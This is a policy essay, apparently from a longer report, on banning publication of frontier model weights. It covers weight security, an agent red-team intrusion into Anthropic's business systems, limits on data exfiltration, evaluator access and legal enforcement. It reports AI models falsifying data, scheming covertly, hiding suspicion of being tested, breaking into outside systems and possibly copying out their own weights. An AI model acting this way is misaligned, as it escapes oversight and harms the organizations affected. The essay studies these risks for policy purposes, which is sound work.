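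The levels gave companies and governments a common vocabulary, which developers still use. RAND based them on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of leading AI companies. It averaged the experts' estimates of which attackers could carry out which kinds of attack, but most experts commented on only a minority of the kinds. The levels also define attackers by how many people, months and dollars they have. AI agents now do some of an attacker's work, so ten professionals can probably achieve more than they could in 2024. A company that met level 3 then may no longer be able to stop the attackers that level 3 describes.

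A separate RAND checklist recommends more specific defenses: encrypting the weights in storage and in transit, keeping them on secure servers and never on employees' own devices, separating the machines that process them from the rest of the network, and controlling who enters the building. It also recommends regular backups, which protect the company from losing its model, but every backup is another copy to guard.

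Developers have said more about the security they aim for than about the level they have reached. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights and a first version of limits on outgoing data. The controls were mainly meant to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. Anthropic did not promise to stop state programs that specifically target the company, or sophisticated insiders, so by its own account its security was well short of level 4. The 2026 policies of Google and Anthropic recommend level 4, or roughly that, for models that can automate AI research, but this does not show that either company has reached it. Outsiders would need an audit to know, and the companies have good reason not to publish the details of their defenses.

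### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

Cathedral, a months-old security startup, tested Anthropic's defenses in October 2026 and said its AI agents had found ways into the company's internal systems in less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral was working under Anthropic's program for outside researchers who report flaws, and that the agents got in through sales, human resources and IT software made by other companies. The agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

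Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral's AI agents had entered a limited set of business systems, but said they never reached the weights, source code or customers' conversations. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) adds that, by Anthropic's account, Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and given up. Anthropic also said that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The two companies still disagree about how serious the findings were and whether Cathedral disclosed all of its testing.

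The case shows that a leading developer's ordinary office software can let strangers in. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, told reporters that connecting outside applications to company systems is already a huge problem for everyone, according to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026). The case doesn't show that a similar team could have taken the weights. If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between business systems and weights held. But this is weak evidence that the weights are safe, because one small company's attempt is a poor guide to what a state agency could do in a year. The messages may also matter more than they seem to, because a rival that learns how a model works can build its own version sooner without the weights.

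### Limiting how fast data can leave

Because the weights are so large, a limit on outgoing data gives security staff time to notice a theft. (It does little for passwords or messages, which anyone can copy in a moment.) The delay is easy to calculate:

Copying time = file size in bits ÷ connection speed in bits per second

Copying one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, a common speed for a home connection, and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

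| File size | At 100 megabits per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 9 days | 93 days |
| 250 gigabytes | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| 50 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 11 hours | 4.6 days |

During OpenAI's September incident, reviewers received an alert within about 18 minutes. In that time, someone copying a 1-terabyte model at 100 megabits per second would get 1.4% of it. At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data center, they would have the whole file. But a limit on transfer speed does little for a company that isn't watching. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January case in which Claude had entered another organization's systems, and a thief could copy 2 terabytes in that time even at 1 megabit per second.

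A smaller file takes proportionally less time to steal. Developers store many models at 16 bits per weight, and a version compressed to 4 bits is a quarter of the size, so the 93 days become 23. A company that compresses its model to serve customers more cheaply also makes it easier to steal, so it should base the limit on the smallest useful version it keeps anywhere.

The other difficulty is that the model's answers to customers have to leave too. A token of text takes up about 4 bytes, so a connection of 1 megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens per second. If each customer receives 50 tokens per second, the connection can serve about 600 of them at once. That might be enough for a model used only by the company's staff, but not for a popular product. RAND lists the need to keep commercial models online among the main obstacles to isolating them. The strictest limits therefore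 suit unreleased models, which are also usually a developer's most capable ones.

Speed limits would also slow a model that tried to copy its own weights out of the company. This gives them an advantage over defenses that focus on people, such as background checks, because the limits work the same way whether a person or a model starts the copying.

### Leaks by people with access

The best-known leaks of leading models did not require breaking in. In its 2024 report, RAND counted at least one and perhaps two permanent leaks of models that were among the best at the time. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a Mistral model.

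In both cases people outside the developer already had the files. This strongly supports letting vetted users run a dangerous model on the developer's servers rather than sending them a copy. As with careless operators, the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of people who hold a copy. Hosted access doesn't remove this problem inside the company, which has to rely on staff permissions and approval by two people.

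A criminal case at OpenAI has drawn attention to insiders. On September 30, 2026, the company found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in a conference room that its executives used. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that security footage showed an engineer near the room about six times that month, though the engineer was not authorized to use it. OpenAI fired the engineer and informed the FBI, which made an arrest on October 9. The company said it had seen no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

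The engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations and is not charged with espionage. The trial will start on January 20, 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026). In late November a judge allowed release on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the judge cited a lack of evidence of spying for the Saudi government. The defense says prosecutors have admitted finding nothing new to support a theory of trade-secret theft, while prosecutors say their investigation is not complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which draws on CNBC's reporting.

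If the accusation is true, someone OpenAI trusted to work in its offices entered an area without permission, and the device stayed there for days. That would be a failure of physical security and a good reason to take insider threats seriously. It would not show that the same person could have copied a terabyte of weights, which would have required getting past different controls. If the accusation is false, the case provides almost no evidence about insiders.

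### How far open models are behind

Perfect security would not stop other developers from training an equally capable model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long that takes. For each major open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as well on an index that combines many tests, then counted the days since. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, 2026, the gap was 64 days. By December 3 it was 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

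Earlier gaps were similar. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, up from its previous estimate of three, so open models have not been steadily closing the gap.

The measured lag also depends on the test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap for hacking, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has probably shortened that gap, since its weights came out in early November and it roughly matched a closed model from June on some of the UK AI Security Institute's tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months when the test questions were public, but 8 to 10 months when they were private. Developers can tune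 a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably more accurate, and indexes built on public tests may make open models look better than they are.

The most relevant measure for loss of control is the length of task a model can finish unsupervised. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated from METR's data that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed models on this measure. It also found that the length of task open models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Faisal's more recent figure for the leading models is a doubling every 3.6 months, and at that rate open models would slowly fall further behind. There is too little data to choose between these forecasts.

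An earlier forecast shows that such trends can mislead. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin predicted from the narrowing gap on an older index that an open model would match the best closed ones on that day. On that date, the gap by Raschka's measure was still 93 days. Interconnects describes open models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up" because closed developers keep moving ahead.

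All these figures compare models that people can already use. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Open models therefore take longer than the published lag to match a model that its developer never offers to customers. A policy on the most dangerous models should start from that longer figure, but nobody outside the companies can measure it.

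### Catching up by distillation

A rival can catch up faster by training on a closed model's answers. RAND counts such imitation among the threats to a model's weights, along with theft and copying. The rival never obtains the original weights, but its own model may have similar abilities, and the first developer cannot shut it down.

None of the defenses against theft help much here, because the company itself sends out the answers through the service it sells. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about 4 gigabytes, 1/250 the size of a 1-terabyte model. Even at 1 megabit per second, sending them would take only about nine hours. Far fewer answers can be enough for some purposes. The researchers who made it cheap to turn Llama 3 405B into a model that reasons at length published only about 1,000 worked examples.

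Developers can make distillation slower and more expensive by checking who their customers are, limiting how much each one can ask, looking for groups of accounts whose questions resemble a training set, and showing a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. But a patient rival can still collect the ordinary answers that a company has to provide to sell its model.

Distillation works best for someone who already has a strong model and the computing power to train it further, and it cannot by itself produce abilities that the original never displays. Training a leading model still takes chips, data and skilled staff. The White House science office's accusation against Moonshot AI, even if accurate, does not establish how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from Moonshot's own work. Keeping the best models away from customers would lengthen the lag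 considerably if distillation contributes most of that ability, but if it contributes little, withholding them would sacrifice a useful product to add only a few weeks to the lag.

### What a delay is worth

At the current lag, a developer that withholds its weights can expect someone to publish a similar model within months. Critics of restrictions conclude that withholding only postpones the problem. The delay can still be useful if people spend it fixing software flaws that the new model finds, teaching cloud companies to recognize a runaway agent, or practicing shutting one down. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could fix the flaws it found.

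An invented example helps separate the value of delay from the value of preparation. Suppose a model's public weights add a 4% chance of serious loss of control each year while the world is unprepared, and 1% once it has prepared. Preparation takes three months from the day the developer first offers the model as a hosted service. The table shows the total risk over the three years from that day.

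| | Nobody prepares | People prepare in the first three months |
|---|---|---|
| Weights public immediately | 12% | 3.75% |
| Similar weights public after three months | 11% | 2.75% |

In this example, the delay reduces the danger by one percentage point whether or not people prepare. If nobody prepares, that is a twelfth of the danger, and the critics are nearly right. It is more than a quarter if people do prepare, because the delay covers the period when they are most exposed. Preparation matters far more than the delay, and some of it would happen even after an immediate release. But only a delay gives the developer time to find out that it should not publish the model at all.

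The lag also has to be long enough for the work that must be done during it. Three months may be enough to fix widely used programs, at least where companies install the fixes promptly, but it is much too short to build a system for monitoring rented chips in several countries or to negotiate a treaty. Governments might lengthen the lag through chip export controls or legal action against distillation, which would help with those longer projects. Faster progress makes a lag of any given length less useful. At Faisal's rate, the tasks that leading models can finish become about 1.8 times as long in 93 days, so preparations for one open model may not suit the next.

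## What researchers lose without the weights

Delaying the release of a model's weights gives people time to study the model, but outsiders can study it only as far as its developer lets them. They can learn a good deal through an ordinary account, but much of the research on loss of control requires more access because it concerns what happens inside the model or how the model changes when someone retrains it.

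### Research that an account does not allow

Researchers need only one example to show that a model can deceive its user. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, accept a hosted model as good enough for this kind of claim. For most other research, they see three obstacles. The company hosting the model may change it at any time. The company also adds hidden instructions, filters and tools, so researchers can't tell which part of the product caused a result. And it usually returns only text, without the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers.

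Without the weights, experiments are hard to repeat because the provider can change or withdraw the model. On a test that asks whether a number is prime, scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn those versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can rerun the test on them. Downloading the weights avoids this problem, though Michaelov and colleagues warn that different hardware or software can still change the results.

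| Research | With an ordinary account | Through an interface the developer supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that a behavior can occur | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretability (how the model works internally) | No, except by inference from its answers | Yes, if the interface shows internal activity |
| Changing internal activity | No | Yes, if the developer permits it |
| Fine-tuning experiments | Sometimes, on data the company accepts | Yes |
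| Tests of tamper resistance | No | Partly, since the developer has to allow each attack |
| Replication | Only while the same version is available | Only while the developer keeps it available |

Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the second and third rows. The company examined the model's internal activity for signs that it suspected a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic found unspoken suspicion at a rate of 6.5%, while the model mentioned suspicion in its written reasoning at a rate of only 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to suspicion, some kinds of misbehavior increased. An outsider who could read only the model's written reasoning would have missed most of this. Estimates also vary a lot between tests and methods. Another of Anthropic's methods found signs of unspoken suspicion 16%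 of the time. This variation is a good reason to let someone else repeat the measurement.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory ran fine-tuning experiments with flawed training data. A company that sells fine-tuning could let customers run similar experiments, but it might reject the flawed data. Tests of tamper resistance need even more freedom, which O'Brien and colleagues had because they trained their own models. However, tamper resistance matters mainly for weights that a developer plans to publish or that someone might steal, so a ban on publication would make some of this research less urgent.

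Even the complete weights don't show how a model came to behave as it does. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that reproducing the training also takes the data and the training code. Apollo Research expects that tests of the finished model won't be enough to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. It therefore wants outsiders to examine versions saved during training, along with the data and the reward signals. A developer could show all of these materials to a few invited researchers, but people who download the finished model normally wouldn't see them.

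### What evaluators say they lack

Evaluators call access "black-box" if they can only send requests and read the output, and "white-box" if they can also examine and change what happens inside. Apollo supported the case for the second kind as early as 2024, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Its statement of May 2026, written with AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, is more specific. It asks developers to give outside evaluators:

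- the model's raw reasoning, not a summary
- permission to fine-tune the model, and versions with fewer safeguards
- the model's internal activity as it produces an answer
- any tool the developer has built to make the model less suspicious of tests.

Outsiders would get the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer could show that outsiders didn't need it. Apollo would benefit from such a rule because it earns part of its income from evaluations, but it also has evidence that the access matters. In a project with OpenAI, researchers edited the reasoning of the model o3. When they removed passages in which o3 considered whether it was in a test, the rate of covert misbehavior rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in other runs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Researchers can run this experiment without a copy of the weights, but they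 need an interface that ordinary customers lack.

Without enough access, researchers can struggle to draw conclusions from a model's test results, as Apollo Research did with GPT-6 Astra. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 41% to 51% of samples, and Apollo had only three days with the model, including two with visible reasoning. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

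If every falsified label came from runs in which Astra didn't mention a test, and about half the runs were of that kind, the rate among them would still be only about 0.3%. Including the runs in which it did mention a test therefore can't hide much misbehavior by itself. The greater concern is that Astra may also have suspected a test in many of the other runs without saying so, as Mythos Preview did. Reading its answers for more days would not settle this, but access to its internal activity might.

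Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful. When Apollo asked Gemini 4 Argon whether it was in an evaluation, the model's supposedly private reasoning included a greeting to "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought."

### Ways to give access without publishing

Supervised interfaces are the most flexible option. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes interfaces that let evaluators read internal activity or fine-tune a model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Deep access carries some danger, since the probabilities behind an answer can reveal parts of a model's design, and an evaluator with enough internal data might be able to reconstruct some of the weights. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these dangers with limits on each account and confidentiality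 agreements.

Remote environments can also keep an evaluator's test questions private. When an evaluator tests a model through the company's ordinary interface, the company receives the questions and could use them in training. In August 2026, AVERI tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google could not see. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the test relied on hardware that certifies which code is running, and on software that hid parts of each side's material from the other. Google still had to be trusted for part of the process. This arrangement doesn't by itself let the evaluator examine the model's internals.

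A company can instead bring researchers into its offices. After the break-in at Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and raw reasoning. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, then invited the researchers back twice, partly to fill gaps they had found in the data. People who download a model would never see records like these, but OpenAI decided whether the researchers could return.

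Gated download gives approved users their own copy of the weights, so they can do everything in the table without asking again. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Hugging Face users can often get access just by sharing a username and an email address, though some developers ask for more. Even strict approval doesn't rule out a leak like LLaMA's, so gated download is a poor compromise for a model whose weights nobody should publish.

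Government institutes can test models without taking a developer's money, and they can use secret information about weapons that private evaluators lack. But they still need the developer's cooperation to see inside a closed model, and they can make mistakes. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models with lowered safeguards had acted outside the boundaries of tests at the UK's AI Security Institute and at Irregular, a private security company. OpenAI is now reviewing how it grants evaluators access to such models. Evaluators who study a model without its safeguards need containment as good as the developer's, and ideally better.

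### Who gets in, who pays and who may publish

A few specialist groups have gained more access in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Even these specialist groups often have little time. The EU's code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

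University researchers mostly get cheaper use of hosted models. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten access programs for academics. Six offered credits and two offered seats, neither of which lets anyone see inside a closed model. Six of the ten did not state how long access would last, and the public terms of eight or nine left it unclear whether researchers needed further university approval before starting work. Lavinda also describes an award of 25 seats for a research team. The university required a review even of free AI tools, and 18 days after the request it had given no substantive answer. This is one case, and Lavinda was the applicant, but it shows that a company can count a team as having access before anyone on the team can use it for research.

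Outside evaluators may also depend on developers for money. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. METR took no fee for investigating the Hugging Face incident, but it used roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. Few university groups could afford to refuse fees, but METR can because donors support it. By August 2026, it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

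Developers also influence what evaluators publish. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has released require testers to get written approval before publishing and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. One excerpt exempts noncommercial research on the public version of a model. An evaluator who finds a problem before release may therefore have to wait for the public version and find the problem again there before publishing. For the Hugging Face report, OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of raw reasoning, although METR's private report to the company included more than 100. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

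A subtler conflict remains even if the company removes nothing. METR acknowledges that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this affected its judgment in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator that needs an invitation to its next investigation is less independent than a researcher with a downloaded model. A legal right of access, with a regulator choosing the evaluators, would remove much of this pressure. Developers have described a more limited role for outsiders. In a report on its members' practices, the industry group Frontier Model Forum (2025) said outside assessments can complement a company's own work "where appropriate".

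People who test a hosted model in good faith but without an invitation may lose their accounts or face a lawsuit if the company's terms forbid attempts to get around its safeguards. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a safe harbor, under which companies would promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. OpenAI's contract excerpts contain no such promise to uninvited testers.

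Even with a safe harbor, testers would need to be careful with autonomous models. A developer can waive its own claims over an attack on its model, but not those of a stranger whose website the model attacks during a test. In tests at Irregular, a model broke into a real site that shared its name with a fictional target. Someone who downloads a model has no account to lose, but strangers would have the same legal rights against them.

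### Many researchers or the newest model

Researchers without access to the most capable models can study older or smaller open ones, but how much this helps depends on whether the findings carry over to the most capable ones. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* gives a reason for doubt, since a weak model may look safe only because it schemes badly. Apollo now spends more of its effort studying how scheming develops as training changes, because tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

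Open models are still of some use for this research. In October 2026, Apollo reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its actions during training will shape its later behavior. Researchers fear something close to this in more capable models, and anyone with enough chips can look for it in GLM-5.3's published weights.

The number of researchers and the quality of their access can offset each other, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a withheld model has a dangerous flaw, and teams search for it independently. Each approved team with deep access has a 20% chance of finding it, and each outside team has a 5% chance if it has the weights of a model with the flaw. There is a 50% chance that an older open model has the same flaw.

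| Who looks for the flaw | Chance that someone finds it |
|---|---|
| 3 approved teams, in the withheld model | 49% |
| 50 outside teams, in the older open model | 46% |
| Both groups | 72% |
| 10 approved teams, in the withheld model | 89% |
| 50 outside teams, in the new model after publication | 92% |

In this example, approving seven more teams achieves nearly as much as publishing the weights, and the developer can still correct the model everywhere if someone finds the flaw. The result depends on the approved teams having real access and using different methods, since ten teams that all run the same tests may find little more than one would.

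Fifty outside teams may also be too many to expect for the largest models. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to estimate its worst-case risks, it asked outsiders to review the work rather than repeat it, because few groups outside the large AI companies had the necessary equipment and skill. The reviewers' advice led OpenAI to change the experiments.

Most of the research in this section could technically be done through supervised access, and supporters of a ban can point out that only a few models would require it, since everyone could still download the rest. But developers now decide who gets such access and for how long, and the models a ban would cover are the ones that most need independent study. A ban would make researchers more dependent on developers by removing the only kind of access that needs nobody's continuing permission. A government that forbids publishing weights should therefore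 also require developers to give several independent teams access to the withheld models, with enough time to study them and the right to publish their findings.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that mainly drove the Hugging Face attack as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, so a policy of publishing the weights of released models would not have given outside researchers access to it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators of such incidents to be able to run the models involved, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Published weights would let investigators run the model but would not give them access to the transcripts, staff or training data.

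## Whether a ban can be written and enforced

A ban on publishing a model's weights must reach the developer before the first upload. In *Where the Weight Lies*, written for the American national security law site Lawfare, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what such a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Writing a ban for the developers in one country is manageable, but most of the difficulty comes from copies and developers elsewhere.

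### What each legal tool can reach

| Tool | Who has to obey | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Companies under the country's law | Can require a license to send weights abroad | Little, since US rules exempt public information |
| Licensing | Developers in the country | Can block a release | Can punish the developer |
| Duties on platforms | Sites that host files | Can require checks before a model goes up | Can remove the easiest copies to find |
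| Liability | Anyone whose assets a court can seize | Gives developers a reason to hold back | Can compensate some victims |
| Conditions on cloud computing | Companies that rent out chips | Can limit who trains a model | Can stop large-scale use on rented chips |

The US came closest to a general control on weights in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a license to export the weights of advanced closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule had a broad exclusion for published weights. A company would have needed a license to send such a model to a customer in Brazil, but not to post the same files for everyone. The Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) found that nothing had replaced it by August.

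The exclusion follows a general principle of American export law, which does not control information already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". The most promising chokepoint is presumably before publication. Afterward, a government can still restrict chips and rented computing power, but not the published weights.

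The US government also considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) described this as nearly certain. The list restricts what people may sell to the companies on it, so a listing could make American technology harder for Moonshot AI to buy. It would not by itself stop anyone in the US from downloading a free model.

A licensing law could make it illegal to publish a sufficiently capable model without permission. Legislators would have to define publication, which is difficult because a model can become public even when its developer restricts access, as LLaMA did after Meta sent it only to approved researchers. They would also have to decide who is responsible when a downloader turns a permitted model into a forbidden one, for example by cheaply training it to reason at length. The developer may have been unable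 to foresee this, and the downloader may be anonymous.

Duties on hosting platforms are easier to enforce because there are only a few large platforms. A platform can recognize an exact copy of a forbidden model by comparing the files' digital fingerprints, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. To catch derivatives, the platform would have to compare the weights themselves or test what each model can do. File-sharing networks have no central operator who could do either.

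Liability would leave the decision with developers but make them pay for the harm they cause, which works poorly for extreme risks. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the developer is worth $10 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $100 million. If it expects to earn more than that from the release, it has a financial reason to go ahead. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but no insurer could cover a trillion dollars.

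Conditions on cloud computing apply to the people who run a model. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access by Chinese companies, according to *Unpacking the Remote Access Rule* (2026), from the think tank CNAS. A separate rule could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough chips to run a leading model, and to refuse to run banned models. But a cloud company often can't tell which model a customer is running, and a business that owns 16 suitable chips doesn't need a cloud company.

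### Whether weights are speech

In the US, a ban would also have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. During the 1990s, opponents of export controls on encryption argued that computer code is speech, and in 2000 a federal appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. Supporters of open weights extend this argument to models, saying that weights are information and that requiring government permission to publish information is censorship.

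In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) makes a related First Amendment case for protecting what models produce, arguing that Americans have a right to receive ideas regardless of the source and that a developer makes expressive choices, much as an editor does, when it selects training data and sets guardrails. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, thinks the most important legal questions in AI all concern the First Amendment.

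Mowshowitz replies that code is technically speech, but so are many things that governments regulate. In 2001, another appeals court treated a program for decrypting DVDs as speech and still upheld an order against posting it online, because the order concerned what the program did rather than what it expressed. That reasoning applies at least as well to weights, because people don't read them. When Lawfare published an article arguing that there is no general right to distribute weights, the blogger Alec Muffett called it "poppycock". He predicted that people would print weights on T-shirts, as campaigners once did with encryption code, though a 1-terabyte model would fill about 500 million shirts at 2,000 characters each.

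Barthold's argument also protects weights less than outputs, since people can still receive a model's answers if someone hosts it. A ban would be most vulnerable in court if officials chose which models to ban based on the opinions those models produce, and safer if they based the choice on a tested ability such as autonomous replication.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway. The US Supreme Court required such protections for film censorship in 1965, when it ruled that a state could review films before their release only if the censors decided promptly and went to court to justify a ban.

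A short deadline is riskier for weights than for films, though, because a developer that publishes weights once the deadline has passed cannot take them back, while a cinema can stop showing a film that a court later bans. The time limit would therefore have to be long enough for thorough tests, and a judge would have to be able to extend it when the results are unclear.

### The June 2026 order

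In June 2026, the US government cut off access to two hosted models over fears about hacking. The case is useful evidence about enforcement, although it did not concern downloads or loss of control.

On June 12, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic needed a license to give them access. The government did not order a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. But Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Lawfare described the order as the first US use of export controls against an AI model rather than chips.

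The government worried that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to do so. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to the statement, the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It warned that withdrawing models over such narrow bypasses would essentially halt all new releases by the leading companies.

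About 100 cybersecurity leaders also objected, signing a letter three days later that said the order took the best models away from defenders, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. The order also raised the question of whether letting someone use a hosted model counts as an export. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes an argument by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who concluded that the government had enormous power over leading models and no coherent legal framework for using it.

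The government lifted the controls after nearly three weeks, and Anthropic began restoring access on July 1. Fable 5 returned gradually, while the government initially cleared Mythos 5 only for US organizations. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, sees the reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while comparable models are available elsewhere. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the ban as evidence that customers could not rely on American models. However, Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards before the government lifted the controls, so the order may have achieved part of what officials wanted.

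A single letter was enough to get two models taken offline worldwide because one company held the weights. If people had already downloaded Fable 5, Anthropic could have shut down its service in response to the letter, but every other copy would have kept running. The nationality rule was unworkable even for a company with customer accounts, so a government is very unlikely to be able to let its own citizens download a model while keeping it from foreigners.

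### Voluntary previews and a leaked bill

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, the White House had published an executive order on advanced AI. Companies may voluntarily let the US government preview a model before any other partner, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defense think tank RUSI. A classified threshold determines which models the arrangement covers. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare described the system that has since developed as licensing in practice.

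*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a CNBC report that the administration was deciding which organizations could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted models. The White House says participation is voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagree.

Anthropic has drafted a bill with clearer procedures. The company had been circulating it confidentially in Congress before Politico published it on October 16. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that evaluators would need no license. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, though the company said it would rewrite that wording.

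A law that makes the government prove its case in court resembles the rule for film censorship, so it might hold up against a free-speech challenge. But the word "imminent" is a problem for loss of control, because a model might become dangerous only when someone gives it better tools a year after release. A judge might not call that risk imminent on the day of publication, which is the last day when blocking the model would help.

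### The rules in Europe and China

The European Union regulates powerful open-weight models without banning them. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about three times what DeepSeek-V3 used. Officials can also classify other models as posing systemic risk. The Act exempts open-source developers from some duties unless their model poses systemic risk, in which case they must evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, as the developer of such a closed model must.

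The EU's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help, as RUSI notes. The European Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the weights were already published, this would end the developer's own distribution but leave existing copies in use. Derivatives are another gap, because the Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who does it would generally not count as the new provider.

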